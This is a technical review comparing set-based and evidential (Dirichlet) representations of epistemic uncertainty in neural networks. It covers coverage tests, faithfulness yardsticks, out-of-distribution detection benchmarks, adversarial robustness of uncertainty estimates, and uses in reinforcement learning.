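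Like random-set networks, the generalized Hartley measure assigns weight to groups of classes. In the example with three networks, the lower probabilities are 0.5 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The lower probability of "cat or dog" is 0.7, which is 0.1 more than the sum for the two classes, so the pair gets a weight of 0.1. The same reasoning gives 0 to "cat or fox", 0.1 to "dog or fox" and the remaining 0.1 to all three. The measure multiplies each weight by the base-2 logarithm of the group's size and adds the results, which gives 0.36 bits. The number of groups doubles with every added class, so the measure is impractical for large numbers of classes.

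Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. In the example it is 0.3, the width of the interval for dog. González-García and colleagues propose a measure based on the largest distance between any two members of the set. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, that distance is also 0.3. Finding it for a hull only requires comparing the corners.

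| Measure | Hull of the three predictions | Interval box |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 0.28 bits | 0.34 bits |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.36 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Sets and distributions compared

Most comparisons between sets and distributions also use different networks, so it is unclear what causes any difference in performance. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the predictions of one ensemble or Bayesian network for each input and representing them both as an equally weighted distribution and as an interval box. The comparison covers six kinds of model and 14 benchmarks, with ten runs of each configuration.

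The table shows results on three of the benchmarks, averaged over models and runs. In selective prediction, the system rejects its most uncertain inputs, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged across rejection rates. The other columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The Wasserstein measure is the distance from the individual predictions to the central prediction that best fits them.

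| Representation and measure | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Ship photographs against corrupted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, Wasserstein | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| Distribution, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Distribution, variance | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Set, generalized Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.856 |
| Set, maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.846 |
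| Set, entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.793 |

Neither representation was consistently better. The Wasserstein measure on distributions was usually best for selective prediction, though by tiny margins, and generalized Hartley on sets was best for detecting unfamiliar images. The choice of measure mattered more than the representation. On SVHN, switching from entropy difference to generalized Hartley on the same sets raised the AUROC by 0.051, while the best set measure beat the best distribution measure by only 0.013. Comparing only mutual information on distributions with generalized Hartley on sets would have made sets look much better than they are.

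The study doesn't settle the argument about ignorance. Both representations came from the same four to ten predictions, so neither could capture any uncertainty beyond the disagreement among the networks. The benchmarks also test only how well the methods rank inputs by uncertainty. Wang and colleagues did not include Dirichlet models or random sets.

### Coverage of human label distributions

Coverage tests the size of a credal set more directly. It is the share of inputs whose true label distribution lies inside the predicted set. Always predicting the set of all distributions would give 100% coverage, so researchers also report efficiency, which is 1 minus the average interval width. The three predictions for the photograph give intervals with widths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the efficiency is 0.77.

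Löhr and colleagues (2025) trained networks on single labels and used the votes of many people as the true distributions. The votes were 100 judgments on each sentence pair in ChaosNLI, about 51 labels for each photograph in CIFAR-10H, and radiologists' ratings of the quality of MRI scans. Credal ensembles based on the hull had low coverage, even with no members discarded. Interval networks came close to predicting a single point and covered few of the human distributions. Relative-likelihood ensembles could reach high coverage with a low enough cutoff, but their sets became wider. On CIFAR-10 they combined high coverage with high efficiency.

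Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with decalibration. On CIFAR-10, decalibration beat the relative-likelihood ensembles in the high-coverage range, giving narrower sets for the same coverage or better coverage for the same width. This is surprising because decalibration uses only the first-order prediction, but it is consistent with what average coverage measures. If the true distributions are usually closer to confident predictions than to less confident ones, a rule that widens the interval when the classifier is less confident can do well on average. It would still fail wherever the classifier is confident because it lacks relevant data.

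The human votes are also only estimates. If half of all people would call an image a cat, the share of cat votes in a sample of 51 has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a narrow set can contain the true distribution but miss the measured one.

The cutoffs don't guarantee any particular coverage, and the best choice depends on the task. In the 2025 experiments, relative-likelihood ensembles detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.948 at a cutoff of 1 but only 0.582 at a cutoff of 0.2, because low cutoffs make the sets wide for familiar images too. Decalibration also scored highest on SVHN at a cutoff of 1, with 0.894. In theory, its set at that cutoff is a single point, so the width that separated the images must have come from imperfect training or numerical error, which makes it hard to interpret as evidence about the data.

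### Can single labels teach the right width?

The earlier argument about single labels also applies to sets, because it doesn't depend on the form of the prediction. A loss that scores one label at a time favors the same set after 9 heads in 10 coin flips as after 900 in 1,000.

The usual loss for interval networks adds the log loss of the upper probabilities on all examples to the log loss of the lower probabilities on the hardest examples in each batch. For a coin with 90% heads, if both parts covered every toss, the total would be smallest when the lower and upper probabilities of heads were both 0.9. Restricting the second part to hard examples can leave a gap between the two probabilities, but its size depends on the fraction of examples chosen rather than on the number of tosses. This fits the finding by Löhr and colleagues that trained interval networks come close to point predictions.

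Random-set networks have the same problem. Achara and colleagues train theirs to predict whether each group of answers contains the correct one, and add a log loss on the answer probabilities. For the coin, both parts of the loss are smallest when the network assigns 0.9 to heads, 0.1 to tails and nothing to the pair, so the width is zero. Any width that remains after training comes from how the network fits or generalizes, because the loss doesn't favor it.

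Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, change the labels instead, training on credal sets. If 70% of annotators choose cat, the set for that image contains every distribution that gives cat at least 0.7. One part of the network minimizes the worst-case loss over each set, another minimizes the best-case loss, and the difference between their predictions gives the width. A single label becomes a set with one member, so both parts have the same target and nothing in the loss makes their predictions differ.

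Even with several annotators, these sets don't measure how much evidence there is. Seven votes out of ten produce the same set as 700 out of 1,000. If thousands of annotators split evenly between two classes on an image, the set is very wide, even though their votes determine the image's label distribution almost exactly. Wang and Chau's performance bound also assumes that each set used in training contains the true distribution. With a single label, this assumption fails whenever the outcome is random.

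Relative likelihood avoids the problem because it multiplies probabilities over the whole dataset instead of averaging a loss. On the log scale, the evidence against a wrong heads probability is a hundred times stronger with 1,000 tosses than with ten tosses in the same proportions. Single labels therefore contain the information needed for the right width, but the learner has to count them. For a neural network, that means identifying which examples are relevant to a given input before counting their labels.

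In the local-likelihood method, that decision is the choice of how far the similarity weights reach. If the training examples lie evenly in a two-dimensional feature space, doubling the reach roughly quadruples the evidence and halves the width of the set, with no change in the data. Löhr and colleagues say the method's sensitivity to the features needs further study, and leave open whether its sets can have formal guarantees.

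## What would count as faithful, and do evidential networks achieve it?

We can call a reported uncertainty wrong only if we have some idea of what the right one is. If a coin lands heads in 9 of 10 tosses, most statisticians would accept a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the estimated probability of heads, but they disagree about how to define the right uncertainty for a network that has seen each photograph once. Jürgens and colleagues compare this disagreement to the old dispute over the right way to do statistical inference, and expect no definite answer.

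### Three yardsticks

One possible standard for faithfulness is the Bayesian posterior, the belief that follows from a prior and the data. For a network, the prior has to specify how the probabilities at different inputs are related, so two people with different priors can get different correct answers from the same data. As *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out, the posterior predictions of deep networks are rarely Dirichlet-shaped, so even an ideal evidential network could only approximate them.

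Bengs and colleagues require, as a minimum, that expected uncertainty never rise as data accumulate and that it vanish in the limit. This requirement needs no prior. It covers only expected uncertainty because a surprising observation can rightly make a learner less sure. For example, someone who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads and sees nine heads in nine tosses has a posterior standard deviation of 0.083, and a tail on the tenth toss raises it to 0.103. The requirement is weak, because a network whose reported spread was always ten times too small would meet it.

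Jürgens and colleagues propose a third standard, the reference distribution. At an input x, this is the distribution of predictions from ordinary first-order networks, each trained on a freshly drawn training set of N examples. They reason that a second-order network is supposed to represent the uncertainty of a first-order predictor learned from data, and that this predictor varies because the data do.

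For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, each prediction is the frequency of heads in a run of tosses. The spread of these predictions is close to the Bayesian spread, both for runs of 10 tosses and for runs of 10,000. For a network, the reference distribution also depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer. Jürgens and colleagues therefore regard it as what a second-order network should output if its design and training are compatible with those of the first-order network, not as the true epistemic uncertainty.

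### Objections to the reference distribution

Retraining shows how much predictions vary, but not whether they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose a learner adds 45 imaginary heads and 45 imaginary tails to every run of ten tosses. For the 0.9 coin, its estimates average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the reference distribution is very narrow but far from the true probability.

*Position* makes this objection to second-order methods in general, and adds that a network trained to estimate the noise level will count systematic error as noise. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the variance that best fits the labels is 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10. The paper's example is an ensemble of ten networks trained on a curve that is hard to learn on the left, where there is almost no noise, and easy to learn on the right, where there is a lot. On the left, the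 ensemble fit the curve poorly, overestimated the noise and reported little epistemic uncertainty.

The same paper extends the reference distribution to cover random starting weights and data order as well as fresh data, training ten networks on each of 20 datasets. The ensemble's spread was too small by this standard because its members all share one dataset. Every other method tested, including bootstrap ensembles, also had too small a spread. *Position* recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. However, variation from random starting weights can persist with unlimited data, so a method that matched the extended reference distribution perfectly might still fail the minimal demand.

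A Bayesian has a different reason to reject retraining, which is that it can show no uncertainty when a learner should have some. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so the reference distribution has zero width even when each run is a single toss. But someone who has seen one head can't know that the coin has two, and under a flat prior their posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.236. In the experiments for *Position*, some Bayesian networks gave higher epistemic uncertainty when data were scarce. *Position* attributes this to their failure to learn the function, but a Bayesian could reply that a learner with so little data ought to be unsure.

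*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a criterion that needs neither retraining nor a prior. It groups the inputs that receive the same second-order prediction. Within each group, the reported variance must equal the average squared difference between first-order predictions sampled from the second-order prediction and the actual frequency of positive labels. Because the criterion compares predictions with group frequencies, it also avoids the problem of bias at individual inputs.

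But the criterion tests only the mean. The average squared gap always equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the two sides match whenever the mean is right. If 70% of a group is positive, Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) both pass, although their variances differ by a factor of 91. A test that uses one label per input could hardly check the width of the predicted distribution, for the same reason that a model can't learn the width from a loss on single labels. The higher-order calibration of Ahdritz and colleagues tests the width, but it needs multiple labels per input.

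### The simulation

Computing a reference distribution requires drawing new training sets at will, so Jürgens and colleagues created a synthetic data source. The input x is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.25 and falls back to 0.5 at x = 0.5. The curve is simple, but the labels are so noisy that estimating it precisely takes a lot of data.

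Jürgens and colleagues used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. They estimated the reference distribution by drawing 100 fresh training sets and training an ordinary network on each with log loss. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers but output the two parameters of a Beta distribution. They trained each evidential network on a single dataset for 5,000 epochs, with either an inner loss, which scores the average prediction, or an outer loss, which scores each prediction and averages the scores. They compared the results for x from 0 to 1, and half of that range had no training data.

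The table combines the results with those of their 40 longer training runs on a single dataset, described earlier:

| Loss | No penalty | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 95% interval close to a single point; Beta parameters still growing after 15,000 epochs | Wider interval, but far from the reference, especially where there were no data; parameters grow much more slowly |
| Inner | Wider interval in the run shown, but very different parameters from run to run | Much less variation between runs |

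The first experiment used a penalty with λ = 0.01. With the outer loss, the exact optimum then has a standard deviation of about 0.05 wherever the true probability is one half, at all three sample sizes. The spread from retraining, however, should shrink by a factor of about three between 100 and 1,000 points. With the inner loss, the penalty usefully makes the result more repeatable, but the result can still have the wrong width.

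Jürgens and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between each evidential prediction and the reference distribution at 100 evenly spaced inputs, for λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It was relatively high both inside and outside the range of the training data, and changing λ had little effect on the pattern.

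This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference distribution pools many datasets, whereas each evidential network sees only one, whose estimate will usually be somewhat off-center. If the reference distribution is normal, a learner that reports exactly the right width around its own dataset's estimate will still be, on average, 0.80 reference standard deviations away from that distribution, compared with 1.13 for a learner that reports no uncertainty. A high distance therefore doesn't show that the width is wrong. The comparison also included only evidential losses, without a Bayesian or bootstrap network to indicate what a good score would be.

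The regression version used the same noisy cubic curve as Meinert and colleagues, with training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The evidential networks closely matched the average prediction of the retrained networks but not their spread. With the outer loss, the distribution over the mean shrank towards a point, and an entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 did not correct the epistemic uncertainty. The distribution over the noise variance had not collapsed by the end of training. With the inner loss, the parameters again varied widely over 40 runs. These networks used an entropy penalty in place of Amini and colleagues' penalty on error times evidence, so the experiment tests their likelihood but not their complete method.

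### The uncertainty budget

Jürgens and colleagues explain the role of λ by rewriting the training problem. Minimizing a loss plus λ times a penalty gives the same solution as minimizing the loss alone with a limit on the total penalty over all training points. Each λ corresponds to one limit, which they call an uncertainty budget. The network can distribute this budget among inputs but can't exceed it.

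Strictly speaking, the limit is on confidence, because the penalty is largest for narrow distributions. Limiting the penalty therefore sets a minimum for total uncertainty. An outer loss always falls as confidence rises, so training pushes total uncertainty down to that minimum. On a given dataset, λ sets the total uncertainty, and the network controls only how it is divided among inputs.

The uncertainty is also not concentrated where data are scarce. Training favours placing confidence on the inputs where it reduces the loss most, which depends on how random the labels are. With log loss and λ = 0.01, the optimal standard deviation is 0.049 for an input with a true probability of 0.5 and 0.031 for one with a true probability of 0.9, however many training examples are nearby. Collecting ten times as much data from the same source also makes the total allowance ten times larger, so the average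 per example stays the same.

Jürgens and colleagues derive from this only that, for any data source, the evidential prediction differs from the reference distribution for some λ and some input, so a designer could answer that a different λ would fix the problem. The earlier example of two coins in one dataset is a stronger argument because no single λ is right for both coins.

### Sample size and λ on real images

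Nobody can draw unlimited fresh datasets of photographs, but testing the minimal demand requires only datasets of different sizes. Shen and colleagues' sample-size test does this, and in it accuracy rose with more data but reported epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly flat. They focused on reverse-KL prior networks, Belief Matching, Posterior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks, and found the same behavior on artificial two-dimensional data made of three clusters. Bootstrap distillation passed the test, so a single network with a Dirichlet output can show uncertainty that falls with more data if the uncertainty in its training targets falls too.

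Shen and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) argue that mutual information lacks two of the properties they list for such a measure. One is that a wider distribution with the same mean should score higher, but mutual information does have this property, because widening a distribution without moving its mean lowers the expected entropy.

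The other criticism is correct. Moving a distribution without changing its width should leave the score unchanged, but a belief split evenly between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 has a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while one split between 0.8 and 1 has 0.075. This matters because predictions tend to move towards 0 and 1 as a classifier improves, so the line could in principle stay flat while the spread shrinks. For Dirichlet distributions, this is unlikely, because Liu and colleagues' approximation for large pseudo-counts doesn't depend on where the mean lies. A flat line therefore suggests that the pseudo-counts were not growing as they should.

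In a second test, Shen and colleagues varied λ while keeping the images and labels the same. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the true randomness in the data was fixed. This effect could easily arise in current practice. Hofman and colleagues, for example, choose a different λ for each dataset and phase it in over 100 epochs for CIFAR-10 but only 5 for ImageNet.

*Position* shows that ensembles can also get the noise level wrong, but this happens because of errors in their predictions, which more data or a better model can reduce. In an evidential network, the dependence on λ remains even when training reaches its optimum.

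### What holds under every yardstick

Pandey and colleagues defend high uncertainty away from the training data as a deliberate, cautious feature of evidential learning, produced by the prior and the penalty. This is a fair reply to the simulation results beyond x = 0.5. A mismatch there counts against the networks only if the reference distribution is the right standard, and a Bayesian might well want a wider interval than retraining gives. But this argument doesn't address Shen and colleagues' sample-size result, which concerns held-out images of the same kind as the training images.

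That result is hard to reconcile with any of the three yardsticks. It fails the minimal demand directly. It also conflicts with the reference distribution, because predictions from retrained networks should agree more closely as their training sets grow. The Bayesian case takes more argument, because there is a prior under which flat uncertainty would be correct. Under this prior, each photograph's class probabilities are unrelated to those of every other, so labels on other photographs give no information about a new one. With log loss and a penalty weight of 1, an evidential network's ideal output at a training image is exactly the posterior from this prior. But nobody could learn to classify new photographs under this prior, and the networks' accuracy rose with more data. Their predictions improved because they used what photographs have in common, which their reported uncertainty did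 not take into account.

Two other failures don't depend on which standard of faithfulness we choose. Without a penalty, an outer loss pushes the prediction towards a point however much data there is, which is unfaithful by any standard when the labels are noisy and the dataset is small. Changing λ also changes the reported width even when the data stay the same. The Wasserstein distances and the finding that all methods report too little uncertainty are less general, since they depend on accepting some version of the reference distribution.

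An experiment on simulated data could overturn this judgment. The experimenter would generate 10 examples near some inputs and 10,000 near others, fix λ in advance, and train an evidential network on single labels without giving it the counts, then repeat everything with a hundred times as much data. A faithful network's standard deviation should be about 30 times larger in the sparse region than in the dense one if the labels are equally random in both, and should fall about tenfold in both regions with the larger dataset. Bayesian and bootstrap networks trained on the same datasets would show how close a good method can get. Since the loss can't reward the right width, a success would have to come from the architecture or the course of training, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test on other data sources without retuning to rule out luck.

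## Does success at detecting unfamiliar inputs show that the uncertainty is right?

Evidential networks fail tests of whether their uncertainty is the right size, but they often detect unfamiliar inputs well, and their defenders treat this as evidence that the uncertainty is sound. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest for inputs unlike the training data, so a survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), counts every method for estimating it as a detector too. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses detection to judge the quality of its uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), which mixes evidential and softmax predictions, acknowledges the critics' results, but it too measures how well its scores separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones.

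### A tenfold error that AUROC can't detect

Suppose a model predicts the angle of a robot's joint with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 degrees at three familiar states, and 1 and 2 degrees at two unfamiliar ones. Both unfamiliar states have larger standard deviations than any familiar one, so the AUROC is 1. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten leaves the AUROC at 1, but the 95% interval at the first state widens from about ±0.2 degrees to ±2 degrees.

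If the original values were right and the errors Gaussian, the larger intervals would be wider than necessary. Dividing the original values by ten would be more dangerous, because the supposed 95% intervals would contain the true angle only about 16% of the time, while the AUROC would still be 1.

Correct uncertainty estimates can also get a mediocre AUROC. A familiar but rare input, with only two or three similar training examples, should get high uncertainty. Ranking it as more uncertain than an unfamiliar input lowers the AUROC, even when the model happens to extrapolate well to the unfamiliar input.

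### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues explain how a network could detect unfamiliar inputs without measuring its own ignorance. A classifier computes a logit f_c for each class, takes exponentials, and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. The free energy of an input is minus the logarithm of that sum:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x)).

Adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy by 1 but doesn't change the probabilities, so the energy is free to carry a separate signal. A detector from 2020 uses it this way. Its training loss adds two penalties to the usual log loss:

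max(0, E(x) − m_in)² on training inputs, and max(0, m_out − E(x))² on unfamiliar ones.

The first pushes the energy of training inputs below a threshold m_in, and the second pushes the energy of unfamiliar inputs above a higher threshold m_out. The designer chooses both thresholds.

If the exponentials of the logits are the parameters of a Dirichlet, their sum is the pseudo-count S. Then S = exp(−E), where E is the energy, so a high pseudo-count means a low energy. With K classes, the evidential losses that Shen and colleagues analyze pull the pseudo-count towards K + 1/λ on training inputs. Prior networks also pull it towards K on unfamiliar inputs. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the two targets are 110 and 10, which correspond to energies of −4.7 and −2.3. A network that reaches both targets separates training inputs from unfamiliar ones perfectly, although neither target depends on the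 amount of data.

The match is only partial for most evidential methods. Sensoy and colleagues don't train their network on unfamiliar inputs, so their loss has no counterpart to the second penalty. Still, if the energy interpretation is right, widening the gap between the two targets should improve detection, and replacing the Dirichlet loss with another loss with similar targets should make little difference. Shen and colleagues tested both predictions.

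### Changing λ, the loss and the extras

In one experiment, researchers trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 and averaged the AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets. Smaller values of λ generally gave better detection. At λ = 0.0001, the loss pushes total evidence toward 10,000 for every training image, although each image has only one label. Tuning λ for detection therefore favors narrower predictions on familiar inputs, regardless of the width the data justify.

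For the second test, Shen and colleagues replaced the KL loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's outputs and those of fixed targets. The target is 1 + 1/λ for the labeled class and 1 for every other class. This loss does not use the Dirichlet distribution, but networks trained with it detected unfamiliar images about as well as before.

The two losses can give considerably different pseudo-counts. For an evenly ambiguous two-class image and λ = 0.01, the KL loss gives 102, while the logarithmic loss sets each parameter to the square root of 101, which gives about 20. Few CIFAR-10 images are that ambiguous, so the difference hardly affects the detection score.

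Density models and out-of-distribution training data did not clearly improve detection on photographs. Belief Matching, which uses neither, averaged 0.943 on CIFAR-10 when Shen and colleagues ranked images by mutual information. The Posterior Network averaged 0.918, and a reverse-KL prior network with CIFAR-100 as its out-of-distribution data averaged 0.760. The prior network scored 0.726 against SVHN, whereas Malinin and Gales had reported 0.982. The Natural Posterior Network averaged 0.200, so it was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, though ranking by differential entropy raised its average to 0.630.

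Shen and colleagues traced some of these problems to specific causes. The prior network did better without batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using averages over each training batch. This sensitivity may explain why papers report such different scores for prior networks. In a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional feature space, the density model correctly gave high uncertainty far from the training features. But the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images among the familiar ones, so the density model couldn't tell them apart.

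Density models and out-of-distribution data did help on a simpler problem with three clusters of points in a plane, where they made more difference than the choice of loss. Belief Matching alone failed to separate the clusters from the empty space around them. So the idea behind these additions is sound, but on photographs it depends on an encoder that keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones.

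### Adversarial tests

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* that the ranking is also fragile. They tested Sensoy and colleagues' network, a Posterior Network, a reverse-KL prior network and a distilled ensemble. For each input, they searched within a fixed distance for the change that would most mislead the network. On CIFAR-10, a change of distance 0.5, if spread evenly, shifts every color value by about 2 levels out of 255.

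Kopetzki and colleagues first used attacks meant to change the predicted class, and checked whether differential entropy could separate the altered images from the originals. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 0.50 and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.31. On CIFAR-10, the four networks scored between 0.42 and 0.57 at a distance of 0.5, and between 0.31 and 0.43 at a distance of 4, so they were often more certain about heavily altered images than about the originals. The Posterior Network did much better on motor measurements from Sensorless Drive, scoring 0.99 at the largest distance.

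Other attacks targeted the uncertainty itself, altering SVHN images to make networks trained on CIFAR-10 confident about them:

| Network | No attack | Distance 0.5 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues | 0.803 | 0.346 | 0.210 |
| Posterior Network | 0.818 | 0.233 | 0.181 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.828 | 0.208 | 0.154 |
| Prior network | 0.544 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

On the standard test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN images, a completely reversed ranking would score 0.154, so the last two networks ranked the images in exactly the wrong order.

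Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common decision. This method can prove that no change to the input below a certain size would alter that decision. With a small amount of noise, the prior network made correct, provably stable decisions for 83% of familiar images but only 4% of unfamiliar ones. For the Posterior Network, the figures were 24% and 99%. It also wrongly flagged 75% of the familiar images as unfamiliar, and those decisions were provably stable too. Training on altered images tended to improve results for one group and worsen them for the other, and it made no network robust on both.

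These are worst cases, so they don't show how the networks behave on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tries to reduce the weakness by training evidential networks to make higher-entropy predictions on attacked images, so that a classifier that can decline to answer rejects more of them. That entropy is computed from the mean class probabilities, a first-order quantity, so the method doesn't depend on the pseudo-count being right.

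### Where evidential methods stand in 2026

Hofman and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, testing more than twenty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the near test sets contain images that resemble the familiar classes, and the far sets contain wildlife photographs and textures. The table shows the average AUROC over three runs. Temperature scaling divides an ordinary network's logits by one constant, fitted on held-out data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a density model to the features of a single trained network.

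| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Sensoy and colleagues | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
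| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural Posterior Network | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |

Sensoy and colleagues' network ranked 19th of 24 on the far ImageNet sets, and the Posterior Network ranked last. Both were closer to the middle on CIFAR-10. In selective prediction on ImageNet, Sensoy and colleagues' network scored 0.907, the Posterior Network scored 0.879 and an ordinary network scored 0.927.

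The evidential methods are faster than ensembles, which took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single model. But the ordinary network, temperature scaling and DDU also need only one pass, and all three beat both evidential methods on the far sets.

A defender could reasonably object to the tuning. Hofman and colleagues mostly used the settings from the original papers. On ImageNet, they started with weights from ordinary training and trained for 20 more epochs, which may be too few to learn a different kind of output. The Posterior Network also had to fit a thousand density models in 16 dimensions, with about 1,300 images for each. Pandey and colleagues, who develop evidential methods themselves, say that many variants need careful tuning for stable performance. Better settings might well improve the scores, but choosing them by detection performance would require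 examples of unfamiliar images, which Sensoy and colleagues' method was meant not to need.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared detectors that use a network's internal features with evidential networks and other rivals. All the models used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the same basic architecture, ResNet-18. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, from 50 classes of CIFAR-100 with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and from random noise. The average AUROC was:

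| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ray's method | 0.948 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.897 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.883 |
| Energy of an ordinary network | 0.880 |
| Ordinary network, highest class probability | 0.867 |
| Evidential network, vacuity | 0.858 |

The energy score outperformed vacuity even though it came from a network that was not trained to estimate uncertainty. This fits Shen and colleagues' interpretation because it suggests that an ordinary network already contains a signal at least as useful as the pseudo-count.

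However, the evidential network was probably undertrained. It classified only 82% of the test images correctly and used a ReLU output, which Pandey and colleagues found prone to stalled training. The ordinary network reached 87%, compared with 95% for the ensemble, so its training may also have stopped too early. Ray's method had an advantage because the last stage of its training used 5,000 SVHN images and noise, and the test included other images of both kinds. A version trained on noise without SVHN still averaged 0.938, so the SVHN images don't explain most of its lead.

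Two other recent benchmarks show how much a score depends on the test data, though neither tests evidential networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set and tests 21 detectors on it. Its error rate is the share of one group, familiar or unfamiliar, that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. One strong network had an average error rate of 21% on older datasets but 65% on the new one. Many older datasets also accidentally contain familiar objects. Replacing eleven of them with cleaned versions cut the average error rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, with no change to any detector.

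*MOOD* (2026) covers models that predict physical properties of materials, a task closer to predicting a robot's next state than to classifying photographs. Across 264 settings, every detector that trained without examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for guessing. The best averaged 0.531. Detectors that succeed on photographs therefore may not work for models of physical systems.

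### Which tests would support more

A good detection score supports using the uncertainty to flag inputs for a person to check, as long as the unfamiliar inputs in practice resemble those in the test. Shen and colleagues accept evidential networks for this purpose. Anyone who wants to use the uncertainty as a number needs other tests, each of which has its own blind spots:

| Test | What it requires | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
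|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC) | Examples of unfamiliar inputs | A wrong ranking | Errors of size that preserve the ranking |
| Interval coverage | Measured outcomes | Intervals that are too narrow or too wide | A wrong split between noise and ignorance |
| Label distributions | Many labels for each input | A wrong variance for the predicted probabilities | Errors on inputs without repeated labels |
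| Sample size | Retraining on larger and smaller datasets | Uncertainty that doesn't fall as data accumulate | An error by a constant factor |

Checking how often the intervals contain the true angle would quickly expose the tenfold error in the robot example. Over 20 test states, correct 95% intervals should contain the true angle about 19 times, while intervals ten times too narrow would contain it only about 3 times. The test states need to include unfamiliar ones, because good coverage on familiar states is little evidence of good coverage elsewhere. When outcomes are noisy, the check tests only total uncertainty, so it can't detect the arbitrary way evidential regression splits that total.

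Label distributions test the epistemic part more directly. In one such test, Johnson and colleagues compared Sensoy and colleagues' network with human votes and found that its predicted variance was about eight times too small.

The sample-size test requires retraining but no extra labels. Shen and colleagues found that evidential uncertainty barely changed with sample size. Hofman and colleagues show the behavior to look for in a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that kept learning from a stream of data. Its epistemic uncertainty rose briefly when the inputs suddenly moved to a new region, then fell as examples from that region accumulated. Its aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisy.

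When outcomes have little noise, an experimenter can combine the last test with the interval check by measuring coverage at each dataset size. If the interval widths were wrong by a constant factor, coverage would be wrong at every size. Coverage would rise with dataset size if the widths didn't depend on the amount of data, because the model's errors would shrink while its intervals stayed the same.

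## Evidential uncertainty in reinforcement learning and robot control

An error in the size of an uncertainty estimate matters only if a decision depends on the size. Suppose a robot stops whenever the standard deviation of its predicted joint angle exceeds a threshold that its engineers chose by looking at which trial runs went wrong. This rule needs only a ranking of states by uncertainty. If every standard deviation were ten times larger, the engineers would have chosen a threshold ten times larger, and the robot would stop in the same places. The size does matter if the robot also keeps a distance from walls equal to twice the standard deviation of its predicted position. If those standard deviations are ten times too large, the robot may stop short of a doorway it could fit through, and if they are ten times too small, it may hit the frame.

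### Choosing experience to learn from

Many reinforcement learning agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. In *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026) store some steps twice, so that the agent trains on them more often. Their network predicts the future reward of each action and uses evidential regression to estimate the epistemic variance of that prediction. The agent stores a step twice if it brought a positive reward and its variance exceeds a threshold, which is the 99th percentile of the variances recorded so far, multiplied by a factor that shrinks during training. Multiplying every variance by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, so the overall scale of the variances doesn't affect which steps are stored twice.

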